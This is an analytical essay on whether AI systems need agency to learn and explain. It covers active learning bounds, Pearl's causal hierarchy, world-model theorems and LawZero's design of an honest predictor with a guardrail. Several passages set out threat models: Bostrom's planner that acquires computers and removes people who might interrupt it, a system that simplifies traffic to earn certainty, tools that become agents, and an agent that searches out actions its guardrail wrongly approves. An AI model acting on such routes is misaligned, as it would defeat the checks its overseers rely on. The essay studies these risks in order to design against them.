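For other problems, choosing the tests does not reduce their number this much. Suppose the material is tough at every temperature except in one band a tenth of a degree wide. There are 1,000 places where the band could be, and a test that misses it rules out only one of them. In the worst case we need on the order of 1,000 tests, however we choose them. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses intervals of this kind to show where active learning stops helping.

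They also show that it matters how freely the learner can choose examples. It may be limited to asking for the labels of examples in a given pool, or it may be able to make up any example it likes. This greatly affects how fast it learns when brittleness depends on both temperature and pressure and a straight line separates brittle from tough. If the examples in the pool lie along a curve, a line can cut off any single one of them, so finding the exceptional example is as slow as finding the narrow band. A learner that can also run tests away from the curve can locate the line quickly.

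| What the learner has to find | Random examples | Choice from a pool | Free choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold on a line | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| A straight boundary in a plane | 1/ε | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| A short interval on a line | 1/ε | 1/ε | 1/ε |

In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang found the exact condition for the large saving when a learner chooses examples from a pool and the labels contain no errors. The number of labels needed grows like log(1/ε) only if a quantity they call the star number is finite. To define it, take one candidate rule and a set of points such that, for each point, some other candidate disagrees with the first rule at that point and nowhere else in the set. The star number is the size of the largest such set. It is 2 for thresholds but infinite for intervals, because a narrow interval can cover any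 one point and miss the rest. Wang and Dughmi remark that relatively few families of rules have a finite star number.

When the answer is a quantity instead of a yes or no, the large saving usually disappears. Sabato and Munos explain in *Active Regression by Stratification* (2014) that a learner fitting such quantities cannot in general improve on the 1/ε rate, although good choices can reduce the constant in front of it. That reduction may still matter a great deal if each measurement is expensive. For classification where the probability of each label varies smoothly, Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao found in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) that the best active learner's error can fall faster than a passive learner's under only one of two conditions on how clearly the best label stands out. Earlier work had treated the two conditions as interchangeable.

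Active learning retains some advantage in a very wide range of settings. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* settled a question open for about two decades by showing that, when no available rule fits the data perfectly, choosing examples always reduces the main term in the number of labels needed. Choosing examples multiplies that term by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule, so the saving is large when that rule is nearly perfect and small when it is often wrong.

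Branwen is therefore right that choosing data helps, but it helps most on problems with a special structure. The theory gives no reason to expect a question about disease or politics to resemble the search for a threshold more than the search for a narrow band.

### Choosing data without preferring outcomes

The active learner in the brittleness example always tests the middle of the remaining range. A more general rule is to choose the test with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. For yes-or-no tests with reliable answers, this is the test whose two outcomes are closest to equally likely. A test with equally likely outcomes yields one bit of information, while a test whose outcome is already 99% certain yields only 0.08 bits on average. Ordinary code could get the probabilities from a predictor and apply this rule.

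This rule passes LawZero's symmetry test for being free of goals, because the program would run the same tests in the same order if we swapped the labels "brittle" and "tough" throughout. It selects actions but has no preference about the temperature at which the material becomes brittle.

Much the same is true of Branwen's examples from inside the network. Developers can use the log score to train a network's attention along with the rest of the network, so "choosing" which words to concentrate on need not involve any reward for what happens in the world. In LawZero's own design, the Explainer makes this kind of choice when it selects which hidden facts to consider. A predictor can therefore have many of the advantages that Branwen attributes to agents.

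A rule that looks only one test ahead can choose badly. A chemist may spend a month purifying a sample, which answers no question by itself but makes all the later tests possible. Looking further ahead means comparing long sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows so fast that a fixed rule soon becomes impractical. A system that has learned from rewards to plan its research might do much better.

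The other complication is that a system can become less uncertain about something by controlling it as well as by studying it. Branwen's essay takes this danger from Nick Bostrom's work on oracles. If developers rewarded a system for being certain about tomorrow's traffic and let it operate the traffic lights, it could earn the reward by making the traffic simpler. The rule is harmless when it is used to select from a list of tests that people have approved, but much less so when a system learns by trial and error which actions leave it most certain.

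Critics of the essay have replied that picking training examples is very far from full autonomy. A program that selects the next batch of images affects nothing outside the training run. Even trading programs, which are among the most autonomous in use, operate under tight limits. But people can write down such limits much more easily for trading than for open-ended work such as managing a company. Still, the reply seems right about the argument from intelligence, because a system could make nearly all the choices on Branwen's list without any power to act in the outside world.

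### Plans that turn a tool into an agent

Yudkowsky's older claim, that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, goes further than the claim about data. A hard problem has too many possible solutions to check one by one, so a system has to decide which lines of thought to pursue. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Branwen quotes, Bostrom imagines software that plans its own search for a solution. If it is intelligent enough, it might plan to start by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt it.

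Karnofsky had replied to Yudkowsky that existing software already runs powerful searches without acting on anything. A chess program examines millions of positions, using a score to select which to examine next, but it can choose only among lines of play. Yudkowsky is right that this search has a target. Bostrom's scenario also requires the search to treat the computer it runs on, and the people around it, as part of the problem. A general system that knows a lot about computers and people could in principle do this, so the chess example offers only limited reassurance.

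*Tools want to become agents*, by Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2012 paper on oracles, describes another way for a tool to lead to an agent. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that creates the agent as a side effect, or one that has people consulting the tool constantly and always following its advice.

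Commenters objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would do just that, as Google Maps does. Armstrong answered that the suggested plan could still be to build an agent. This seems correct for Karnofsky's kind of tool, which searches for the best action. A predictor doesn't search for plans, but its users might ask how likely they are to reach a goal if they keep making the decisions themselves, and how likely they are to reach it if they let an AI decide. If the second probability is higher, an honest predictor's answers will show that. The users would still choose whether to let the AI decide, but under the economic pressure that Branwen describes.

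### The forecast in late 2026

Branwen predicted that people would systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse. For general-purpose AI, this has come true. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, noted that the leading companies were building agents because users wanted them and investors were excited about them. It also cited measurements by the research organization METR showing exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. As of late 2026, the strongest models on sale all work as agents. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued in 2019 that tools for narrow tasks would win out economically, but so far the market for general assistants has favored agents.

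Several of the predictions about learning have also come true. Today's agents search for their own sources, run programs to check their work and decide how long to reason. Developers use rewards to improve these choices. Branwen also expected AI systems to take over the design of AI systems. In July 2025, two OpenAI researchers said they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself.

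The claim that tools must be less intelligent than agents has held up less well. Branwen wrote that a tool can't improve itself by its own efforts, because it only gives its best guess from a static set of data. Base models learned languages, programming and a great deal of science from just such a set, and the agents of 2026 are built on that knowledge. The agents' success doesn't show how a pure predictor with the same data and computing power would compare, since nearly all of them were trained with both prediction and reinforcement learning. Branwen also called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This fits today's systems, which acquire most of their knowledge by prediction and then learn from rewards how to use it.

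## The case that explanation requires acting on the world

Branwen's agents learn faster because they choose their own data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a more basic objection to passive learning, which is that it cannot answer some questions about causes, however much the learner observes. This is a serious problem for LawZero, because an explanation has to support claims about what would happen if something were different.

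### Observing, intervening and imagining

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. At the level of observing, we might ask how often people who took an aspirin still have a headache an hour later. At the level of intervening, we ask whether our own headache will go away if we take one now. The answers can differ, because people with mild headaches may not bother with aspirin. At the level of imagining, or the counterfactual level, we ask whether a headache that went away after we took aspirin would have gone away without it.

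*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines all three levels with one kind of model. Each variable in the model has a rule that computes its value from other variables and from chance factors outside the model. To observe, we let all the rules run. The intervention do(x) replaces the rule for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other rules alone. To answer a counterfactual question, we keep the chance factors as they were in one actual case, replace a rule, and run the model again.

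### Two lamps that always agree

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are always both on (1) or both off (0), and each state is equally common. A hidden coin flip might control lamp X, which in turn controls lamp Y, or the coin flip might control both lamps directly.

| | X causes Y | A hidden factor causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for X | X = coin | X = coin |
| Rule for Y | Y = X | Y = coin |
| Chance that Y is on when we see that X is on | 1 | 1 |
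| Chance that Y is on when we force X on | 1 | 0.5 |

The two theories predict the same results when we only watch the lamps, but different results when we switch lamp X on ourselves. If X causes Y, then P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 1. If the coin controls both lamps, Y still follows the coin, so the probability is 0.5.

Predictive training cannot separate the theories, because both give every record a probability of one half. Each theory's log score is 0.69 per record, so the totals are still identical after a million records. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the prior odds unchanged. The preference for short theories doesn't help much either, since the two sets of rules are about equally long. A Bayesian predictor that started with even odds would always answer 0.75 to the question about forcing X on, which accurately reflects its uncertainty but isn't the right probability under either theory.

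An experiment would settle the matter quickly. If we force X on once and Y stays off, X does not control Y. If we force X on ten times and Y comes on every time, the odds that X causes Y rise to 1,024 to 1.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

In their causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that for almost every causal model, there is another model that matches it on all questions at one level of the causal hierarchy but differs from it on some question at the next.

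If any of the variables in a model depend on each other, observations alone never determine the effects of every intervention. We can always build a rival model in which one hidden factor determines everything, as the coin does for the lamps, and it will fit the same observations perfectly.

Experiments generally can't determine what would have happened to someone under a different treatment. There are a few exceptions, but a causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. Suppose half the patients in a drug trial survive, with or without the drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, who would have lived without it. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. The trial would come out the same either way, so even a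 perfect experiment on the whole population couldn't determine whether the drug killed that patient.

Bareinboim and colleagues add that more computing time doesn't help. This casts doubt on the hope that a large enough network will find the causes in passive records by itself.

The researchers who proved the theorem warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. It guarantees that if a learner has only lower-level data and no other knowledge of how the data arose, some question at the higher level stays open, but others may have definite answers. A learner can also use the results of experiments that other people ran, because it doesn't matter who performs an intervention.

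### What assumptions can add

Medical researchers often have to estimate a drug's effect from records of ordinary treatment. These records can make a harmful drug look excellent. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a drug kills more people than it saves, yet 74% of the patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't.

The explanation is that some patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension but to only 10% of the others. Most people who take the drug would therefore probably have survived without it. Hypertension is a confounder, meaning that it is linked to both the treatment and the outcome and so creates a misleading correlation between them.

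To correct for this, we compare patients who have the same hypertension status and then weight each group by its share of the whole population:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is survival, z is whether the patient has hypertension, and the sum runs over both values of z.

| Patients | Share of population | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
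| With hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Without hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Everyone, as recorded | 100% | 74% | 32% |
| Everyone, after adjustment | 100% | 25% | 40% |

If everyone took the drug, the survival rate would be 1.00 × 0.2375 + 0.016 × 0.7625, or about 0.25. If no one took it, the rate would be 0.70 × 0.2375 + 0.307 × 0.7625, or about 0.40. We can therefore work out without an experiment that giving the drug to everyone would lower survival by 15 percentage points, although the raw records suggest a gain of 42.

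The calculation assumes that once we know whether a patient has hypertension, the doctors' choice of treatment gives us no further information about the patient's chances. If doctors also reacted to something that the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looked, the adjusted figures could be wrong, and we couldn't tell from the records. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) shows exactly when data from a lower level can answer a causal question, given a diagram of which variables may influence which. The remaining difficulty is getting the diagram right.

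An accident can sometimes partly substitute for an experiment. Suppose the drug's supplier runs out for a month, and every patient who arrives in that month goes untreated. The shortage has nothing to do with anybody's health, so we can compare these patients with those who arrived just before and after, without knowing how doctors normally choose whom to treat. Economists and epidemiologists call this a natural experiment. It also assumes that the shortage did not affect survival in any other way, for example by driving the sickest patients to another hospital.

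Correlations among three or more variables can also provide clues about what causes what. If A and B are unrelated but each is correlated with C, then C cannot be causing them both, because that would make A and B related. Influence has to flow into C, unless two effects cancel exactly. The two lamps can't provide this kind of clue because there is no third variable.

A system trained on text has more evidence about the causal diagram than one trained only on a table of patients, because its data include prescribing guidelines, doctors' notes and arguments between statisticians. LawZero's predictor could treat the diagram as another hidden fact, so its answer about the drug should be uncertain when the diagram is in real doubt.

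### Learning from other people's experiments

Human writing also records a vast number of interventions. One notebook entry reporting that someone forced lamp X on ten times, and that Y came on each time, is better evidence that X causes Y than a million passive records of the lamps. LawZero's format would turn this entry into "this person wrote that she forced X on", so the predictor would also have to estimate whether she was honest and careful.

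Pearl argued in 2018 that a system that only optimizes some property of observed data can never get past the level of observing. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, replied that passively collected data can include the results of other people's experiments, such as those reported in scientific papers. They then asked whether a system could learn from such records how to do experiments of its own.

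The experiment used a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, linked by a new random set of causes in each round. An expert program first intervened on every variable in turn to see what each one affected. It then received a target variable and chose the intervention that would raise it the most. The learner never acted during training and only learned to predict the expert's recorded actions.

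The training records covered 1,277 causal structures, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. In the test, the learner ran its own experiments in worlds where D was the main influence on E, and then had to raise E. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than simpler strategies did, such as following correlations or repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. So the learner had picked up a method for finding causes and could apply it to a causal link it had never seen.

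The result depended heavily on the variety of the records. With 428 structures the learner generalized less well, and with 195 it did poorly. It also needed to act during the test. When Lampinen and colleagues let it only watch the variables before choosing, it did much worse, as we would expect from the lamp example, because a strategy for experimenting doesn't reveal the causes in a new system until somebody carries out the experiments.

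In a further test, they gave Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, a game described in words. The model could change an object's color, shape or texture to find out which property earned a reward. In the prompt's four worked examples, that property was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

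These worlds are tiny compared with a biology laboratory, and the researchers expect systems that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies. Their experiments are still good evidence against the claim that passive training can teach nothing about intervention. The results are less reassuring about safety, because the learner became an agent that pursued whatever target it was given, even though it was trained without rewards.

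### The era of experience

An archive can't contain the result of an experiment that nobody has done. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a much broader argument about the limits of human data. They accept that imitating people has given language models very general abilities, but they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They also think that progress from human data alone is already slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025).

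The prediction fits Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson." The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarizes the lesson as the view that the biggest advances come from machines that improve themselves with huge computing power and little built-in knowledge. But the lesson doesn't clearly favor agents over predictors, since predictive training on enormous data sets is also a general method that improves with more computing power.

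"Learning from experience" combines collecting new data by acting with rewarding a system for what its actions bring about, but developers could separate the two. If a laboratory robot runs a thousand tests from a list that scientists have approved, a predictor can learn from the log as it would from any other record. It gets data from new interventions without being rewarded for their results. Silver and Sutton are surely right that science needs fresh data, so somebody or something has to act. But this doesn't show that the system that explains the results must also act or be rewarded. Rewards might still help whichever system chooses the tests.

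### The leap to a new theory

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that even plentiful data would not be enough. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy uses Einstein's general theory of relativity as a test case and concludes that a language model with the knowledge of Einstein's time could not have invented it.

Zahavy divides reasoning into three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. In Zahavy's view, language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly have derived Einstein's equations from the right starting assumptions, but could not have come up with those assumptions.

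Einstein had very little data to fit. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and experiments had confirmed one of its odder features, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Much of the evidence for general relativity, such as the bending of starlight by the Sun, came only after Einstein had finished the theory.

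Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist dropped would seem to fall exactly as they do on Earth, so Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity were locally the same. Zahavy attributes this step to a simulated physical experience that text can't supply. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a simulated world in which an AI can intervene, for example by cutting the elevator's cable, instead of only watching.

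Other researchers quickly disputed the role of the body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) points out that Max Planck's leap involved no bodily experience or physical interaction. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested part of the question by giving models problems in which the obvious answer broke the stated constraints and only one other answer satisfied them. Several models correctly abandoned the obvious answer. This falls short of Einstein's achievement, since he had to find the constraints himself.

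*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) reports that the limit remains in dispute now that laboratory work has confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist, an AI research system. Proposing a hypothesis that fits within existing biology is a smaller step than proposing a new theory of gravity, but it is still abduction in Peirce's sense.

I think Zahavy has identified a real weakness in how data fitting searches for theories, but acting on the world is not the only way to fix it. Einstein's elevator was a thought experiment. An ideal Bayesian learner would have general relativity on its list of theories from the start, and would give it more weight as the evidence from Mercury accumulated. A real network has to find the theory first, and the log score offers little guidance when the old theory already predicts almost everything. A preference for short theories might help,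 but Zahavy replies that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect. Einstein worked through two years of complicated and incorrect equations to reach it.

In LawZero's design, the Explainer, the component that proposes hidden facts, would do this search. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries in a narrow band of conjectures that the data make plausible but don't settle, and derives a limit on the expected number of discoveries a model makes for each false conjecture in that band. LawZero's system could tolerate many false conjectures because the predictor checks them, but nobody knows how to train an Explainer that would come up with the elevator.

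### What competent agents must know

Two sets of theorems from Google DeepMind link action to understanding by assuming that a system performs well and deriving what it must have learned.

Richens and Everitt (2024) show in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions across a large enough set of interventions, or changes someone makes to that environment. They measure how good the decisions are by regret, the gap between the system's average score and the best possible one. The model's error shrinks with the regret, and with no regret the model is exact.

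The proof reconstructs the causal model from the system's decisions. Suppose lamp Y comes on with probability a when we force X on, and we want to find a. We tell a perfect decision-maker that we will force Y off with probability q and otherwise force X on, then ask it to bet on whether Y will be on. Y will be on with probability (1 − q) × a, so the best bet changes from "on" to "off" where this equals one half. If the decision-maker switches at q = 0.375, then a must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. By finding many such switching points, Richens and Everitt recover the entire model, including links between variables that the decision-maker never observes.

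The proofs cover only tasks in which the decision does not affect the outcome, such as classifying an image or forecasting the weather, so they apply to predictors despite the word "agents" in the title. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. To assess their risks well without a period of trial and error, the doctor, or a medical AI in the same position, must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

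This supports LawZero's expectation that causal knowledge is what carries over to new conditions. It also shows that LawZero's requirement is demanding. Richens and Everitt stress that no system can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. However well it is trained, a predictor that has only observational data on the two lamps cannot be reliable once people start switching them by hand.

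In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. The world model here is a table of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The researchers can extract it by offering the agent a choice of goals. For example, a maintenance robot might be told to either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If a competent robot goes for the engineer, the repair was probably less likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probabilities.

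For an agent that can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in a probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action leads to a certain state half the time, we can recover that probability to within 7.5 percentage points from an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals in a row and does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent. With 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.75 points. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that cannot.

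These results show that a sufficiently competent agent must have a world model. People sometimes take them as evidence that understanding comes from agency, but they don't show that a world model requires an agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and possibly much harder. Richens and Everitt also prove that a good causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any goal, so a system can learn the model before it has a goal.

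The experiment in the 2025 paper illustrates this. The researchers created an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained their agent on a record of randomly chosen actions. As the record grew longer, the agent could handle longer sequences of sub-goals, and the world model the researchers extracted from the agent became more accurate. The record contained many interventions, but nobody had chosen any of them to bring about a particular outcome.

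## The case for a predictor at the core and agency outside it

If a system can learn how the world works before it has a goal, developers could use separate pieces of software for learning and for choosing actions. A large network would learn to predict, and a short, readable program around it would contain the goal and choose the actions.

### An intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared language models to forklifts. A forklift lets almost anyone lift 300 kilograms, but the driver chooses where it goes. Barak suggested that a model trained to predict text can similarly add intelligence to any agent, whether a person or another program.

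Barak's main argument is that if intelligence grows with the computing power developers spend on a model, most of that intelligence has to come from training they can do in bulk. Barak gave the figure of 3.6 trillion training steps. Existing text already contains the right answer to each prediction, so a step takes almost no time. A system that learns by acting has to wait for the world to respond. At one second per response, 3.6 trillion responses would take about 114,000 years.

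Running many copies at once weakens this argument where responses are fast. At one second per response, a million copies would need only six weeks, and a code-writing program often gets a response in less than a second. But if each response takes a day, as in many biology experiments, a million copies would still need almost 10,000 years.

Barak estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computing power used to train models like GPT-3.5, and called the remaining training a light "adapter". This figure is out of date because developers now rely much more on training with rewards. Computing power is also a poor guide to how useful each kind of training is. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin recalled that the models of a year or two earlier were extremely knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page, and needed a great deal of extra training to become good at such tasks.

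Barak claimed that most of an agent's intelligence comes from a part that isn't an agent. Many agents can share that part, so Barak thought a world of competing agents was more likely than one dominated by a single system, though not necessarily safer. Barak did not claim that tools could replace agents, or that people must approve every action.

### Many small services

In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed a different division of labor in a report on "comprehensive AI services". Each service does one limited job with limited time and resources, then stops. For example, a company that wants a new pump could use one service to propose designs, another to simulate them and a third to look for faults, and its engineers would choose among the designs. Services would also develop new services, so AI could improve quickly without any single system rewriting itself.

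Drexler's services don't have to be pure predictors. Developers could train the design service with rewards for good pumps, because its safety comes from the limits on its job. LawZero instead limits how the system is trained, and would let a single predictor answer questions about anything.

Drexler's limits are hard to maintain when nobody can divide the work in advance. Someone who runs a company, for example, has to decide every day what the next job is. If a program makes that decision, the services together pursue a goal, even though each stops when its own job is done.

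### From oracle to agent

LawZero began with a design closer to a pure oracle. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described a system that would average over two theories if both fitted the data equally well. It would have no goal of finding out which was right, and users could not give it one.

A month later, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the next step after the guardrail would be an "agentic Scientist AI" based on the same honest predictor. Wiblin thought the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI had until then been that people want agents and it wasn't one.

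Bengio said the change was partly one of presentation, because his talks had concentrated on safe oracles. This seems fair, since he had already described non-agentic AI as the possible start of a path to safe agents in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. In 2026 he added the claim that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could be extended to an agent.

### Choosing among three actions

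People can get decisions out of a predictor by asking it about actions. Bengio's example is to ask how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. For each candidate action a, the program around the predictor Q could request two numbers:

Q(goal met and no harm | do(a))

Q(harm | do(a))

The program discards any action whose probability of harm is above a threshold, then carries out the remaining action with the highest first number. If none remains, it calls a person.

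Suppose a shop's website goes down at 11 a.m. and the goal is to restore it by noon. The designers count any loss or leak of customer data as harm and set the threshold at 2%.

| Action | Goal met and no harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 55% | 0.2% |
| Restore last night's backup | 74% | 1.5% |
| Switch off the security filter | 88% | 9% |

Switching off the filter has the highest chance of success, but the guardrail blocks it, so the program restores the backup instead. This separate check is necessary because the chance of success doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Another hour offline and a leak of every customer's address both count as failures, although the leak is far worse.

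LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes "explicit agency", which people deliberately build around a model as a visible loop, from "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behavior that emerges from training without anyone having designed it. When agency is explicit, an engineer can read the loop's goal and threshold in the code and change either one.

The guardrail in the July 2026 paper compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it. Bengio and colleagues point out that this comparison makes sense only if inaction is the cautious choice. A program driving a car can't just stop making decisions, so its designers would have to give it a safe fallback, such as pulling over.

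Something also has to propose the candidate actions. Bengio and colleagues allow the outer program to consult an untrusted agent, as long as the predictor checks its proposals. They accept that the whole system may then be an agent even though the predictor isn't.

Longer tasks complicate the calculation. The chance that restarting the server will get the website running by noon depends on what the program does if the restart fails, so the predictor also has to forecast the program's later choices. The program could instead query the predictor about complete plans, but ten options at each of six steps make a million plans.

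In the agent that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours, the same network would also learn a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. The network could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without being rewarded for results. With a policy, the agent wouldn't have to check every plan. But part of the choice would then happen inside the network, where engineers can't read it.

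### The best of many estimates

The action with the highest estimated chance of success tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Suppose ten actions all have a 60% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by five percentage points in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will probably be an overestimate. On average it will be about 68%, although the chosen action still has only a 60% chance of success.

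The bias grows with the number of candidates. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest of N estimates exceeds the truth on average by at most

σ √(2 ln N)

| Candidates | Average of the highest estimate | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64% | 60% |
| 10 | 68% | 60% |
| 100 | 73% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 60% |

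Errors in the safety check are more serious. Suppose there are many shortcuts like switching off the filter, each with a 9% chance of harm, and the predictor mistakenly puts one in a thousand of them below the 2% threshold. The chance that at least one gets through is 1% if the program considers ten shortcuts and 63% if it considers a thousand. The program will then choose that shortcut if it also looks like the best way to reach the goal.

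An exact Bayesian posterior would not have this bias, because it would already account for the chance that a high estimate is too high by chance. Suppose the true chances of success vary by about five points around 60%, and raw estimates are also off by about five points. A raw estimate of 80% should then be corrected to 70%. Choosing the highest of the corrected estimates introduces no bias on average.

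The problem therefore comes from the difference between the trained network and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that large differences become rare on the questions users typically ask. A program that searches through a million actions is likely to reach some very unusual questions, so large differences are a greater risk for it than for a person who asks only a few.

More computing power removes some of the error. If the predictor averages its answer over 100 random draws of hidden facts, chance alone can cause a typical error of up to five percentage points. Using 10,000 draws would reduce this to half a point, but it wouldn't remove a mistake the network has learned, because that mistake affects every draw.

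Bengio acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. He called it hopeless to defend an imperfect guardrail against an agent built to defeat it.

His solution is for the developers to control both the policy and the guardrail. They would train the policy not to exploit places where the guardrail is uncertain. The predictor would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and the program would reject an action if the answer about it seemed unreliable. This should help a great deal if the estimates are usually accurate. If they aren't, a long search will tend to find actions for which the predictor gives a wrong answer and a high estimate of its reliability.

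### An agent's own actions are not evidence

The program must also use do(a) for the actions it has already taken. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a game in which one box contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. In these records, the prize is in box 1 whenever the expert opens box 1.

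The model then has to play without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it will conclude that the prize must be in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The correct probability is one half, because a random choice reveals nothing about the boxes:

P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1

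P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion, and a language model can make it in conversation. In their imagined example, a fast-food chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are.

A system can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them. When it updates its theories with Bayes' rule, it should count how likely each theory made the result and ignore how likely each theory made the action.

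The same mistake could easily occur with the shop's website. Suppose only three in four backups are intact, and engineers always check a backup before they restore it. In the company's records, restoring a backup works 99% of the time. The program hasn't checked last night's backup, so its own chance of success is 99% of three quarters, the 74% in the table. If it treated its choice like an engineer's, it would estimate 99%. After restoring the backup, it might also treat its own log entry as evidence that somebody had checked the files.

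Ortega and colleagues show that assuming success and asking which action an expert would have taken generally fails for the same reason. If we assume that restoring the backup worked, we also assume that the backup was intact, which the program doesn't know.

Self-delusion occurs only when a relevant fact is hidden. If the model's input shows where the prize is, the prediction is the same whether an action is treated as an observation or an intervention. The correction also requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box put the prize into it, a prediction that the box certainly contains the prize would be correct. An agent built on a predictor therefore depends on causal knowledge that passive data sometimes can't supply.

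Bengio and colleagues already require their predictor to treat its published answers as interventions. Publishing an answer may change the predictor's predictions about the future, but it must not change its inferences about the past. An agent would need the same rule for every action in its log.

### What the July paper leaves out

In April 2026, Bengio said he could give similar guarantees for the predictor and for an agent built on it. In the July paper, he and his colleagues make the argument only for the predictor. They exclude the safety of agents built on it, which they list as future work. They also leave out deliberate misuse and whether the guarantees hold when several predictors interact.

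The missing argument matters because agents act many times. Suppose every step of a task has an independent 1% chance of causing harm. Each step passes a 2% threshold, but the chance of at least one harm over 50 steps is about 40%. Bengio and colleagues recognize that risk could accumulate this way. One remedy they mention is a risk budget for the whole deployment that each output partly uses up, but they leave the details to later work.

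In its later explanation of the paper, LawZero says agency has a legitimate role in outer code that people can audit. LawZero promises more posts about the design, but the explanation doesn't include a safety argument for the agent.

### One loop away

If a short program can turn a predictor into an agent, anyone with access to the predictor can write that program. Wiblin raised this with Bengio as an earlier criticism of the plan. A commenter on Barak's essay made the same point about language models, adding that competition encourages people to turn them into agents, and gave the example of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that runs a language model in a loop. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves say that a scaffold can easily give goals to a predictive model.

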